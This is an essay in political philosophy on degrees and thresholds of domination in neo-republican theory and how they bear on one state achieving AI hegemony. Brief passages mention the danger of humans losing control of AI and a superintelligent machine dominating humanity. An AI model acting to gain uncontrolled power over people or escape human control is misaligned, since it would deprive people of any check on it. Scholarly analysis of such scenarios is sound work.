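# Degrees and Thresholds of Domination in Neo-Republican Theory, and What They Imply for AI Hegemony

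## What domination means and why its degrees matter

Neo-republicanism is a school of political philosophy that defines freedom as the absence of domination. On this view, a person is unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that power is never used. The same holds for a people under another state's power. The idea goes back to ancient Rome, where the opposite of the free citizen was the slave, who had a *dominus*, or master. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, recovered it from Roman and early modern texts, and the philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to turn it into a present-day theory. Frank Lovett has developed a version centred on public rules, and Cécile Laborde has written on what non-domination demands across borders.

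Neo-republicans generally hold that domination comes in degrees, so they need to say how much of it is tolerable. This question has taken on new relevance in international politics because some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that a state with a large enough lead in the technology could override the choices of every other state. That looks like domination on the largest scale yet. But strong states can already coerce weak ones, and most people accept this without much protest. It is not obvious what would entitle them to object to AI hegemony while tolerating the power that strong states already have.

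### The benevolent master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* introduces the theory with a standard example about slavery. A master may legally treat his slaves as he pleases, but he happens to be well-meaning and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is simply the absence of interference, the view Isaiah Berlin made famous, then these slaves have a good deal of freedom, and more than the slaves of a cruel master. On this view, a slave also becomes freer as he gets better at reading his master's moods and keeping him happy.

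He is certainly better off, but neo-republicans deny that he is any freer, because he still has a master and does everything with that master's permission. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) makes the same point with Berlin's metaphor of open doors. For Berlin, a choice is free when every option is an open door, including the options the person doesn't want. Pettit replies by imagining a doorkeeper who can shut any of these doors whenever he likes. The person may walk through the door they prefer, but the doorkeeper is in charge. Pettit's modern examples are a husband who has powers by law or custom that his wife lacks, and an employer who can fire at will. The husband may be kind, and may even wish he did not have the power, but his wife still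 depends on him staying kind.

The example of the benevolent master is persuasive, but slavery is wrong in so many ways that a reader's horror at it may come from something other than domination. Niko Kolodny, a critic of the neo-republicans, thinks the real complaint is about ranking as another person's inferior. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) grants that slavery can motivate either complaint and argues that the two reflect different ideals, each with its own attractions. That seems fair. The example still shows that some serious complaint remains when the interference stops, and neo-republicans build on that.

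### Interference, control and robustness

An agent interferes with someone's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a penalised version, or misrepresenting it. Pettit also counts a credible threat to do any of these as interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the three forms with a bicycle. A neighbour who drives over it removes the option of riding. If he slashes a tyre, he replaces that option with a more troublesome one, riding after a repair. If he convinces a gullible owner that only idiots cycle, he misrepresents the option. In Pettit's account, a reward that the person can refuse is not interference, because it adds an option and leaves the existing ones in place. Bad weather is not interference either, because only an agent can interfere, whether an individual, a company or a state.

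Someone is dominated when another agent has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, whether or not the agent uses it. Power is uncontrolled when its holder can use it at will and the people subject to it have no check on it. Older texts say "arbitrary" instead of "uncontrolled", which has caused confusion because in ordinary English an arbitrary decision is a bad one. Pettit insists that the term is descriptive, so a benevolent master's power is arbitrary even if he never does anything unjust with it.

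Interference can also occur without domination. In an example of Pettit's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only at a day's notice, however hard she pleads. When he refuses to hand them over immediately, he blocks something she wants at that moment. But she controls his power over her, because he is following her instructions and she can have the keys the next day. It is harder to say what a whole population would need to control its government in a comparable way, and neo-republicans disagree about it. Lovett looks for effective rules that everyone knows, while Pettit looks for control by the people subject to the power.

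The descriptive definition matters because, if "dominating" meant "unjust", nobody could coherently call any amount of domination tolerable, and an argument that starts from domination people accept would fail from the outset. Some theorists do build injustice into the concept. Pettit and Lovett do not, so their usage leaves open how bad any particular case of domination is.

The last element of the definition is that protection against interference must be robust, meaning that it would hold even if the powerful party had a change of heart. Suppose the kindly master wakes up tomorrow in a rage. If no law or court stands in his way, the slave's safety today rested only on his good temper. If a law forbids him to use the whip, and judges enforce it, the slave was to that extent protected all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the robustness requirement and suggests that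 it may be the central insight of neo-republicanism. Under this requirement, neither flattery nor the master's promise to behave can set the slave free, because both affect only what the master wants to do, not what he is able to do.

Robustness concerns only changes in what an agent wants, given the power it already has, a limit that critics sometimes miss. Pettit separates this from the possibility that an agent might later acquire such power. A person subject to existing power of this kind is already dominated, while a person who might become subject to it is only at risk of domination. Without this distinction, everyone would always be unfree, since any crowd of strangers might in principle organise and gang up on anyone. The distinction also means that a state does not yet dominate others merely because it might one day gain overwhelming power through AI. An objection to its hegemony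 is therefore an objection to creating a new relation of domination.

### Private parties, states and peoples

Neo-republicans distinguish two sources of domination. Private parties, such as husbands, employers and large corporations, can hold dominating power (*dominium*), and so can the state (*imperium*). On Pettit's account, the remedy for private domination is law, including employment law, family law and enough welfare provision that nobody has to accept a bad bargain in order to eat. His example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Even complete goodwill from Torvald would not make Nora free, because the law would still leave him with power over her, and only a change in the law can remove it. But a state strong enough to protect everyone in Nora's position is also strong enough to dominate all its citizens, so they need some control over how it uses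 its power.

A people can also be in the slave's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a colony whose imperial ruler grants it no political rights but, out of benign neglect, hardly governs it. The colonists revolt and win, and their own government then passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom were the absence of interference, independence would have made them less free, which few people believe. Joseph Priestley made a similar point in 1769 about the lightly taxed American colonies, arguing that England's power to make the colonists pay one penny was also a power to take their last penny.

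So the benevolent master has a close counterpart among states. *Digital Domination (2025)*, an essay on republican liberty and AI, cites Skinner on the need to protect states from international domination, including by corporations with global reach. Unlike spouses, though, states have no government above them strong enough to enforce a law on the strongest. It is also not obvious why the domination of a people should matter as such. Pettit assumes that it matters because of what it does to the individuals who make up the people.

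### Scales and thresholds

A binary property is one that a thing either has or lacks, while a scalar property comes in degrees. The two often go together, as in drink-driving law. The alcohol in a driver's blood is a matter of degree, but the driver is either over the legal limit or not, and most American states set that limit at 0.08 per cent. Drivers at 0.02 and 0.07 are equally within the law, although the second is more dangerous. Legislators chose the limit for a purpose, and it does not mean that 0.07 is harmless. Many European countries have set a lower limit.

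Neo-republicans hold that domination comes in degrees. For Pettit, any degree of it reduces a person's freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of children, who are inevitably in their parents' power. When Western legal systems introduced children's rights, they reduced that power without abolishing it, and children became freer, though not fully free. In 1785 William Paley, an English philosopher and clergyman, complained that advocates of this kind of liberty treated it as all or nothing. Pettit rejects the charge and lists several respects in which one agent's power over another's choice can be greater or smaller. Broadly, domination varies in intensity (how strongly a given choice is exposed) and in extent (how many choices are exposed and how important they are).

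Yet the Romans drew a binary contrast between the free citizen and the slave, and Pettit wants to keep that too. In his theory, being a *free person* is a status that people have when they are adequately protected, equally with others, in the choices that matter for living well in their society. Two people can both have this status even if one is richer or has more options. For Pettit, then, the domination of a single choice may always be pro tanto bad, meaning bad as far as it goes, though something else may outweigh it. Whether it is "indubitably objectionable" is a separate question, and depends on whether it reaches the choices on which a person's free status rests. People pass his eyeball test, a rough guide to adequate protection, if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

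Strong people can overpower weak ones, and persuasive people can talk the gullible out of their savings. If every such power made its target simply unfree, domination would be everywhere, and there would be little point in complaining about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers now call this the problem of "cheap domination". Treating domination as a matter of degree is one solution, because a person can then acknowledge living with a little of it and still find slavery intolerable.

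### The argument from existing domination

In this report, AI hegemony means that one state, through much stronger AI, could override the choices of all the others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that a state with such a decisive advantage could turn international relations from anarchy, in which no authority stands above the states, into hierarchy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance altogether, "leaving the fate of rivals subject to its will". That phrase comes very close to the neo-republican definition of domination, and it applies no matter how mildly the state with the monopoly behaves.

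Nobody knows whether any state could reach such a position. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to wear any lead away. The argument from existing domination starts from the supposition that some state does get there:

1. The present international order contains domination: some states have uncontrolled power to interfere in the choices of others.
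2. Most people accept this order, domination included.
3. AI hegemony would be more of the same: one state would have uncontrolled power to interfere in the choices of all the others.
4. Whoever accepts one arrangement although it dominates cannot consistently reject another on the ground that it dominates.
5. So most people cannot consistently reject AI hegemony on the ground that it dominates.

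The conclusion removes only one objection to AI hegemony, the one a neo-republican would raise first. People can still oppose AI hegemony for other reasons, such as the danger that a race for it would start a war or end with humans losing control of the technology. Rendall and colleagues stress both dangers.

Luck (2024) makes an argument of the same form in *Freedom, AI and God*. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that people should not want even a friendly superintelligent machine to exist, because it would dominate humanity, since it could interfere at will and nobody could overthrow it. Luck replies that God would have at least as much power and that humans could not remove God either, so anyone who would like God to exist must reject some step of Sparrow's reasoning. As in the argument about states, accepting one dominator blocks an objection to another. A reader who does not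 want God to exist can therefore reject Luck's argument at its first step. Premise 2 has the corresponding role in the argument about states.

Premise 1 hardly depends on whether domination comes in degrees, provided that a single uncontrolled power is enough to count as domination. If the term applies only above some threshold, the premise is harder to establish, because one must show that weak states today lack adequate protection, not just that they have stronger neighbours. Premise 2 has an ambiguity that appears only when domination is treated as a matter of degree. People who accept the present order might accept domination as such, or only about as much of it as exists now.

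Premises 3 and 4 depend most on whether domination is binary or scalar. "More of the same" can mean the same kind of thing or a larger quantity of it. If domination is binary, only the first meaning matters, because both arrangements have the property, and premise 4 requires little more than treating like cases alike. If domination is scalar, a defender of premise 4 must also show either that the amount of domination does not affect whether it is a ground for rejection, or that the two amounts are close enough to justify the same verdict.

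## The dimensions along which domination varies

Domination has no single measure. Neo-republicans who write about its degrees list several dimensions that can vary independently, and their lists overlap but don't fully match. The differences between lists affect who counts as more dominated than whom.

### Intensity and extent

Pettit introduced his two main dimensions of domination in the 1996 article "Freedom as Antipower". According to its Portuguese translation, *Liberdade como antipoder* (2010), full domination requires a power to interfere both with impunity and at will. An agent can interfere with impunity if it would face no penalty, would not have to justify itself to anyone and would forgo no benefit. It can interfere at will if it need not wait for some independent ground, such as an offence.

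An agent who fully meets both conditions and can interfere easily has absolutely arbitrary power. Pettit thinks some slave-owners and despots had such power but that it is rare elsewhere. More often, an agent's power is slightly constrained. In his examples, a husband can beat his wife for disobeying but risks mild censure from the neighbours, and a teacher can punish pupils but needs an excuse, even if a flimsy one. These constraints make their power less intense than the slave-owner's, though still considerable.

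Extent concerns how much of a person's life the power covers. An employer may dominate a worker in the workplace but have no power over her elsewhere. Pettit says it is better to be dominated in fewer areas of life, and in peripheral activities rather than central ones.

Pettit's book *Republicanism* followed in 1997. His *Sommario per punti* (2000), a numbered summary of the book printed in its Italian edition, is more exact about the intensity of domination, which he says depends on how severe the interference would be, how easily the dominator could carry it out, and how arbitrary it would be. He has kept to roughly this list. In *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple* (2002) he again mentions ease, arbitrariness and the range of choices, and his 2026 paper still defines domination as a power to interfere "at will, or more or less at will".

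Intensity therefore combines severity, ease and arbitrariness. In a firm, for example, the director may be able to dismiss a worker only after a formal hearing, while the foreman can put her on the worst shift immediately and without giving a reason. The director could do her more harm, but the foreman could act more easily and with fewer checks. Ranking the two powers by intensity requires deciding how much weight to give severity relative to ease and arbitrariness.

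Pettit's summary also applies "intensity" and "extent" to freedom, where "extent" has a slightly different meaning. Freedom grows in intensity when dominating agents lose power, and in extent when natural, cultural, legal or other limits recede. In his 2002 article, Pettit says that poverty, illness and a fair system of law only "condition" freedom, whereas domination "compromises" it. A tenant may have few undominated choices because her landlord controls the rest, or because she is poor and lives somewhere remote. Only the landlord dominates her, although poverty may make her easier to dominate.

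The two dimensions can conflict. With a fixed budget, a labour inspectorate might enforce ten protections loosely or five strictly. Legislation can involve the same trade-off. A law that bans at-will firing also rules out some contracts workers might have wanted, such as a better-paid job with no notice period on either side. Workers then have fewer choices but more protection in those that remain.

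Pettit ranks intensity first. In his summary he says only that various considerations favour this ranking, but the 2002 article suggests what the main one might be. There he compares domination without interference, as under a kindly master, with interference without domination, as under a fair law. He reads Skinner as holding that the two are equally bad. Pettit himself thinks the kindly master is worse, because the master compromises freedom, while the law only restricts the range in which people exercise it. His chief evidence is that earlier republicans condemned kindly masters and hardly ever complained of fair laws. This is good evidence about the republican tradition but a weaker reason for anyone outside it, who may think that making freedom very secure does not make up for leaving people very little they can do.

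The ranking has consequences for children and for equality. Pettit writes that a republican state may allow children a smaller range of undominated choices than adults when their development requires it, but may not tolerate any domination of them. Similarly, the state maximizes non-domination only if people enjoy it with equal intensity, though not necessarily to an equal extent.

This asymmetry makes sense if we think of protection as a shield, an image that Beaumont (2019) uses in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination* to explain Pettit's later terms. "Breadth" is the range of choices that the shields cover, and "depth" is how strong the shields are. If a man's shield is much stronger than his neighbour's, he can interfere with her and she can do little in return. A richer man's wider choice of holidays does not expose her in this way. But inequality of extent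 is not always harmless, because wealth can also buy power over other people, and Pettit lists financial influence among the resources that dominators use.

Intensity also cannot take absolute priority. If it did, a state could do best by protecting a single choice perfectly and neglecting all the others, though nobody would call its citizens free. Pettit avoids this result because he holds that a free person needs protection in all the choices that matter.

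### The cost of leaving

Intensity and extent don't measure how hard it would be to escape domination. Two workers may have the same boss, with the same powers over both, but only one has another job offer. Most people would say the boss dominates that worker less.

Lovett defines domination as a matter of degree. According to Washington University in St. Louis' page on his 2010 book, *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, people suffer domination "to the extent that they are dependent on a social relationship" in which someone else wields arbitrary power over them. Under this definition, domination varies with how dependent the weaker party is, how much more power the stronger party has, and how arbitrary that power is. Dependence is a matter of exit costs, or what a person would lose or risk by leaving. These costs are about as high as they can be for a slave whose master would kill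 her for running away.

Treating exit costs separately also suggests different remedies. BIEN, a network that studies basic income, says in its notice of *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2012) that Lovett carefully discusses an unconditional income for everyone. Such a payment would make it easier to leave a bad employer, even if the employer kept the same legal power to dismiss people.

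Requiring a relationship also helps keep the concept of domination from applying too widely. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* points out that a mere capacity to interfere is far too common to pick out the social relations the concept was meant for. But if a mugger dominates only when he attacks, the theory is back to counting interference. On Lovett's definition, a passer-by does not depend on any social relationship with a potential mugger, so there are no exit costs to measure. Some readers will find it hard to accept that this definition also excludes a stranger with a gun, whose power is severe, easy to use and unchecked for five minutes.

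It is less clear that a difference in power should count as a separate dimension from arbitrariness. In *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae sets out a tempting argument that arbitrary power must be unequal. If two people can harm each other equally, each can restrain the other by threatening to retaliate, so neither's power looks arbitrary. If so, scoring a relationship on both dimensions risks counting the same fact twice. But unequal power need not be arbitrary. A judge has far more power than a defendant, and in a decent legal system very little of it is arbitrary.

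### Lazar's four dimensions

Lazar (2021), in *Micro-domination*, asks what would have to change for an existing relationship to become more dominating. He gives four answers, each with an example:

- **Costlier exit.** A stay-at-home wife's skills lose their market value the longer she is out of work, so divorce becomes more expensive for her.
- **Greater power.** Parliament weakens the law on domestic violence, and a husband no longer risks prosecution for certain assaults.
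- **A wider range of choices.** A landlord who could evict a tenant only for unpaid rent or illegal drugs gains the power to evict her over what she cooks or reads.
- **Weightier choices.** An employer in a chemical plant could always choose between kinds of protective clothing. After safety standards fall, he can choose to give a worker none.

Like Lovett's, the list includes exit costs, but it separates two things that Pettit's "extent" combines, the number of choices and their importance. Separating them is an improvement, because the chemical plant and the nosy landlord are bad in different ways. Importance is hard to define, however. A choice may be important because a bad outcome would cause serious harm, or because the person cares about it, and Lazar devotes much of his article to the difference. He also argues that powers over trivial choices can add up to something serious, so scoring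 a relationship's powers one at a time is unreliable.

Lazar's four dimensions do not list arbitrariness separately, although his definition of domination requires that the victim not control how the other party uses its power. The domestic violence example covers part of it, because the husband gains impunity without getting any stronger when Parliament weakens the law. But an employer who must win over an elected works council before using any of his powers seems less dominating than one who need not, and it is not obvious which dimension captures that difference. Lazar presents his four as "some options", so he may not have meant the list to be complete.

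### Control as a rise in probability

Pettit came closer to a numerical measure of control in *A Republican Law of Peoples*, a 2010 article about relations between states. He treats the degree of one agent's control over another as the probability that the other will do what the controller wants when the controller is present, minus the probability that it would do so without the controller.

Suppose Torvald wants Nora to stay at home tonight. If he had no say in the matter, the chance that she would stay in is 0.5. With Torvald watching and ready to stop her at the door, it is 0.9. His control over this choice is the difference, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. He may not have to do anything, since Nora knows that he is watching. Pettit calls this kind of control invigilation, and the measure has the merit of registering it even when there is no interference to observe. The measure uses the probability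 that Nora complies. How likely Torvald is to interfere, and whether that likelihood matters, are separate questions.

The measure gives odd results when the two people want the same thing. If the chance that Nora would stay in anyway is 0.95, Torvald can raise that chance by at most 0.05, so a wife who has learned to like whatever her husband likes appears almost uncontrolled. The result is worse for a benevolent master who wants his slave to do as she pleases. She would do that without him, so the rise is zero, even though he could stop her whenever he liked.

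One possible repair is to measure how far the master could raise the probability of anything he might come to want. This figure is high for both the kindly master and the cruel one, but it is much harder to estimate because it depends on what would happen if a master had wishes he has never had.

The repaired measure would still have other problems. When Bob keeps the keys to Andrea's drinks cupboard, he may raise the chance of a sober evening from 0.5 to 0.9, the same 0.4 increase that Torvald achieves. Bob does not dominate her, because he is acting on her instructions. A friend with a good argument might produce the same increase without removing any option. The figure also does not reflect what is at stake, so 0.4 counts the same for choosing a hat as for deciding whether to leave a marriage. At best, it measures one component of the intensity of domination in a single choice.

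In his 2024 chapter, Pettit says that one agent controls another in a choice to the extent that it can choose at will to hinder one of the options. The control may be "virtual or standby", with no hindrance ever taking place. This definition deals with both the contented wife and the kindly master, because what either party wants no longer matters. Since it doesn't mention probability, it also no longer gives a number for the degree of control. The phrase "to the extent that" still implies degrees, but Pettit supplies no unit for them.

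### Comparing three relationships

Relationships are hard to compare without an agreed unit. Lazar gives no scores, but some invented ones show where the difficulty lies. In relationship A, a live-in housekeeper's employer decides when she eats, sleeps and sees her friends. In B, a factory worker's manager has some say over safety equipment. In C, an office worker's boss controls little except her timetable, but she would lose her whole pension if she left. Each relationship gets a score from 1 (low) to 4 (high) on each of Lazar's dimensions.

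| Relationship | Exit cost | Power | Range | Weight of choices | Total, equal weights | Total, exit cost doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (housekeeper) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| B (factory worker) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| C (office worker) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 12 |

A scores higher than B on exit cost, power and range, and the same on the weight of the choices. A is therefore more dominating, and we can tell without comparing the totals. Someone who cares mostly about exit costs and someone who cares mostly about range will agree on this, provided that both count every dimension at least a little.

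A and C cannot be ranked without weights, because C has the higher exit cost and A is higher on every other dimension. With equal weights, A totals 12 and C totals 8. C catches up only if exit cost counts five times as much as each of the other dimensions, when both total 24. People can therefore agree that A ranks above C without agreeing on exact weights, as long as they all give exit cost less than five times the weight of each other dimension.

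There is much less room for agreement about B and C, which tie at 8 when the weights are equal. If exit cost counts double, the office worker is more dominated, by 12 to 10. If range counts double, the factory worker is more dominated, by 10 to 9. Both weightings are defensible. Someone who thinks being trapped is the essence of domination will give more weight to exit cost, and someone who cares most about how much of a worker's life a boss can interfere in will give more weight to range.

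Mathematicians call a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order. Leaving a pair unranked is different from calling it equal. If B and C were equally dominating, making C slightly worse in any respect should make it the more dominating of the two. But someone who has no settled view about how exit cost compares with range may still be unable to rank them after a slight change.

The totals also depend on the size of the steps between scores. If the scores record only an order from lower to higher, the size of those steps is arbitrary, and the top exit cost could be labelled 6 instead of 4. That would put C ahead of B by 10 to 8 without any change in the weights or in the office worker's life. A would still rank above B under any relabelling that preserves the order of the scores.

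Adding the scores may be a mistake in any case. On Lazar's definition, there is no domination if the person can leave the relationship without loss. Yet if the housekeeper could do so, her scores on the other dimensions would still add up to 9. Multiplying the scores would correctly give zero. It would also break the tie between B and C, whose scores multiply to 12 and 8. The choice between adding and multiplying can therefore determine who counts as more dominated, and the neo-republican definition does not clearly favour either method.

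### What "more dominated" can mean

The safest meaning of "more dominated" is the one that applies to A and B: worse on at least one dimension and no better on any other. It is useful because a reform often changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. When Parliament weakens the domestic violence law in Lazar's example, we can see that the affected wives become more dominated without settling how power compares with exit cost. Comparisons between different people in different situations usually involve trade-offs, and there "more dominated" means more dominated given certain weights. Those weights express a view about what is bad in domination. They can be better or worse supported, but learning more facts about the factory or the office won't settle what they should be.

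Some theories need more than a partial order. Lovett holds, in the passage that BIEN quotes, that societies are just so far as they "minimize the expected sum total domination" of their members, counting each member's equally. Counting members equally settles how to weigh one person against another, but a sum also requires a way to weigh the dimensions against each other and a unit of domination that means the same thing for everyone. With only a partial order, we cannot say whether a policy has reduced the sum if it slightly reduces the domination of many office workers but increases that of a few housekeepers.

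Thresholds have the same problem. A legislature can set a drink-driving limit because blood alcohol lies on a single scale. With four scales, a limit could be a ceiling on each dimension or on a combined total, and the two can give different results for the same situation. If no score may exceed 3, the housekeeper's and the office worker's situations are both intolerable and the factory worker's is not. If the total may not exceed 10, only the housekeeper's is intolerable.

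## Whether a power unlikely to be used still dominates

Neo-republicans hold that a kindly master substantially dominates his slaves even if he will probably never whip them, and that a well-meaning superpower likewise dominates its weak neighbours. If the degree of domination depended on how likely interference was, both would dominate very little. The difficulty is that if likelihood doesn't matter, a crowd of strangers also seems to dominate anyone who walks past, since the crowd could always attack her.

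### The case for probability

Philosophers who measure freedom by probability define it as the absence of interference. According to *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer, and Robert Goodin with Frank Jackson ("Freedom from Fear", 2007) hold that people are less free the more likely others are to interfere with them. They can agree that a kindly master's slave is less free than other people. Carter's reason, which *Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes, is that for people under domination "the probability of their suffering constraints is always greater", other things being equal. A master who may legally whip a man is more likely to do it than a stranger who would go to prison for it.

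Moen (2024) explains in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* that, on the theory Carter and Kramer defend, a guard makes a prisoner unfree to leave even if the prisoner never tries the door, because the guard would stop him if he did. On this theory, freedom depends on how likely it is that someone would stop a person who tried to act, so a slave can't become free by learning to want only what the master allows.

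Probability also provides a common unit, which the neo-republican lists of dimensions lack, and gives remote dangers little weight. Gerald Gaus imagined an ex-Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s because maintaining them was his hobby. He did not want to fire them, and nobody else knew about them. Gaus accepts that everyone was a little less secure than they thought, but he finds it very odd to say that everyone became freer when the general gave the missiles up.

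### Pettit's reply

Pettit answered Goodin and Jackson in "Freedom and Probability" (2008). One of his objections is that if freedom depended on the likelihood of interference, a slave could become freer by charming his master. This objection, which Moen calls "liberation by ingratiation", extends Berlin's point that people can't free themselves by giving up the desires that others would frustrate.

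Carter and Kramer answer that a slave who must flatter his master in order to go to market has lost the option of going to market without flattering him. Counting combinations of actions, rather than single actions, captures this loss. This explains much of what is degrading about the courtier's life, but it doesn't cover a master who is kind without any encouragement and would stay kind even if the slave were rude.

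Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower everyone nearby but lives as a recluse. According to Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), Kramer holds that the giant dominates his neighbours but takes away none of their freedom. Kramer and Pettit therefore agree that a power unlikely to be used can dominate, but disagree about whether to call this a loss of freedom. Simpson worries that the debate may stall there, with one side stressing that the giant could interfere and the other that he won't.

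Pettit's 2008 article gives probability a role. Bryan (2021) reports in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* that Pettit calls his position "bounded probabilism". Pettit takes into account the probability that someone will become a master, but disregards the probability that a master will use the whip.

### Two landlords

Suppose Rosa's landlord may evict her whenever he likes, without penalty, but he is fond of her and there is only a 1% chance that he will do it this year. Tom's landlord would face a heavy fine for evicting him, but he badly wants the flat for his nephew, and there is a 20% chance that he will evict Tom anyway. Eviction would harm both tenants equally.

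*Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett 2019) offers a simple model for comparing the two cases. A powerful party interferes with someone if the value it places on stopping her, *v*, is greater than the cost of stopping her, *c*. For Rosa's landlord, *c* is zero, so the slightest wish to evict her is enough. For Tom's landlord, *c* is the fine, so the wish to evict him must be strong enough to outweigh it.

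The overall chance of eviction is therefore the chance that the landlord wants it (*v* is above zero) multiplied by the chance that he goes through with it if he does. Some invented figures fit the case:

| Tenant | Chance that the landlord wants to evict | Chance that he evicts if he wants to | Overall chance of eviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Tom | 80% | 25% | 20% |

Tom is twenty times worse off than Rosa if we measure by the probability of interference. Neo-republicans look instead at the middle column of figures. Lovett and Pettit write in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019) that protecting someone always means raising the probability that the powerful party will not interfere, whatever its inclination. Rosa is therefore more dominated than Tom, because she has no such protection, while the fine protects him three times out of four.

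Swapping the landlords' feelings shows what each measure tracks. If Rosa's landlord wanted her flat as much as Tom's landlord wants Tom's, her chance of eviction would rise to 80%. If Tom's landlord were as fond of him as Rosa's is of her, his chance would fall to 0.25%. The law protects Tom better than Rosa, who has been luckier in her landlord.

Most people would still rather be Rosa, at least for this year, and neo-republicans needn't disagree. In his 2026 paper Pettit distinguishes two grounds for concern about someone who has power over you. The first is that they may interfere, which should concern you more the more probable it is. The second is that you are in their power, which remains a concern however unlikely they are to interfere. Tom has more to worry about on the first ground and Rosa on the second, so calling her more dominated doesn't imply that she is worse off overall.

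A benevolent hegemon has the same kind of power over other states that Rosa's landlord has over her. It has little wish to interfere, but nothing would stop it if it wanted to. It therefore dominates very little if domination is measured by the probability of interference, but about as much as possible if it is measured by the power to interfere. That power is why Pettit does not want even a benevolent world policeman.

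Even if freedom is measured by the probability of interference, a hegemon that is unlikely to interfere can still threaten it. A 1% chance of interference each year, if the years are independent, becomes a chance of more than 20% over 23 years, and the hegemon's later leaders may be less kind than its present ones. Anyone who measures freedom by expected interference should also multiply the probability by the severity, so a small chance that one state will ruin another may count for more than a large chance of a trade dispute. Measuring freedom in these ways can therefore give strong reasons to fear a hegemon, but those reasons depend on forecasts of its behaviour, and a sufficiently reassuring forecast would remove them.

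### Which wishes count

Rosa is more dominated than Tom, but Tom may still lack enough protection. No law can guard against every wish that anyone might have. Moen shows that if freedom required safety in every possible social situation, nobody living among others could be free to do anything, because some possible combination of other people's preferences would always lead someone to interfere. Neo-republicans must therefore exclude some possibilities, and Moen thinks their account of which ones to exclude is too vague to settle whether their kind of freedom is possible.

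Ingham and Lovett try to be more exact. In their example, a housemate could lock his friend in the house but would get a long prison sentence for it. Only someone deranged would be willing to do it anyway, and they think it is normally reasonable to ignore the possibility that a person has such preferences. They call such a person an "ignorable" type, and say that a constraint is sufficient when only ignorable types would interfere in spite of it. By this test, the fine in Tom's case is too small or too rarely collected, because landlords who would pay it can hardly be ignored if there is a one-in-five chance that his is one of them.

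But this seems to let probability back in, since it is hard to explain why we can ignore the deranged housemate without mentioning how rare such people are. The neo-republican can reply that rarity matters only once a penalty already deters ordinary people. A master who would whip his slave if he felt like it needs only an ordinary bad mood to do so, and we can't ignore that possibility however kind he is now. In terms of the model, I'd say a constraint changes *c*, while kindness changes only *v*.

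Gaus's general has *c* close to zero, so he fails the test. Lovett could instead exclude him because he has no social relationship with his potential victims. Bryan thinks this exclusion is unjustified and accepts that the general dominates people, even those who have never heard of him. Bryan takes the example to show where protection is weak. Better tracking of decommissioned weapons, enforceable rules on who holds them and missile defences would reduce the general's power even if his character stayed the same.

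Those reforms are sensible, but some of the oddity remains. The general's power is severe, easy to use and unchecked, so on Pettit's account of intensity it should rank among the worst cases of domination, above the power of most employers. Few people would agree with that ranking. Perhaps the general seems harmless because he can't use a secret weapon to give orders, and people who think of domination mainly as being made to obey will find his power a poor example of it.

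### When any group could gang up

The general exists and has missiles, but groups that have never formed raise a different problem, which Keith Dowding named the coalition problem in 2011. He wrote that for any person at any time, "there is always a coalition of others" who could stop that person from doing something. If the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, everyone is always dominated, and no reform could change that.

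Christian List and Pettit replied that only agents can dominate, and that a collection of people is an agent only if it is organised to form common judgements and act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a professor and a roomful of students. The students could drive the professor out if they all chose to, but they have no shared plan or way of making one, so the group has no will that the professor could be subject to.

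Simpson found a problem with this reply. Neo-republicans want citizens to control the state, by revolution if all else fails. Citizens in general are not a group agent, since they disagree about nearly everything and have no procedure except the state's for settling what they jointly think. Yet Pettit says they have the power to resist, which implies that some groups have powers before they organise.

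Simpson develops the point with two cases, each with three masters and one slave. It takes two masters to overpower the slave. In the first case, one master is ready to attack and the other two are benevolent. Either benevolent master could bring about an attack by changing her mind, so the slave is clearly at their mercy. In the second case, all three are benevolent, so two would have to change their minds. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated, because he would be wise to stay in his masters' favor and only their goodwill restrains them.

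He applies the same argument to a real setting. A young Dalit, from the group that the caste system treats as untouchable, draws water at a well in rural India that upper castes also use. The young man can fight off one attacker but not two. An angry Brahmin is looking for someone to help attack him, so his safety depends on the bystanders refusing. If everyone in the village sincerely rejected caste, he would be much safer, but only because other people's beliefs had changed, and neo-republicans have always said that a change of heart in the powerful can't make anyone free.

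One might answer that no single villager has power over him. This fits a test Kolodny had suggested, which asks whether interference would happen if one person wanted to interfere and everyone else's will stayed the same. With three benevolent masters, it would not. But Simpson points out that, by the same test, nobody on a beach has the power to rescue a swimmer whom only a human chain could reach. It would be strange to say that the power to save him didn't exist until people had linked arms. Simpson proposes also asking what would happen if several people who could coordinate all wanted to interfere.

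Republican freedom is therefore impossible whether or not people who could coordinate have a joint power before they do so. If they have it, citizens can control their state, but any few of them can also dominate any individual. If they don't, citizens can't control their state, and the state dominates them all.

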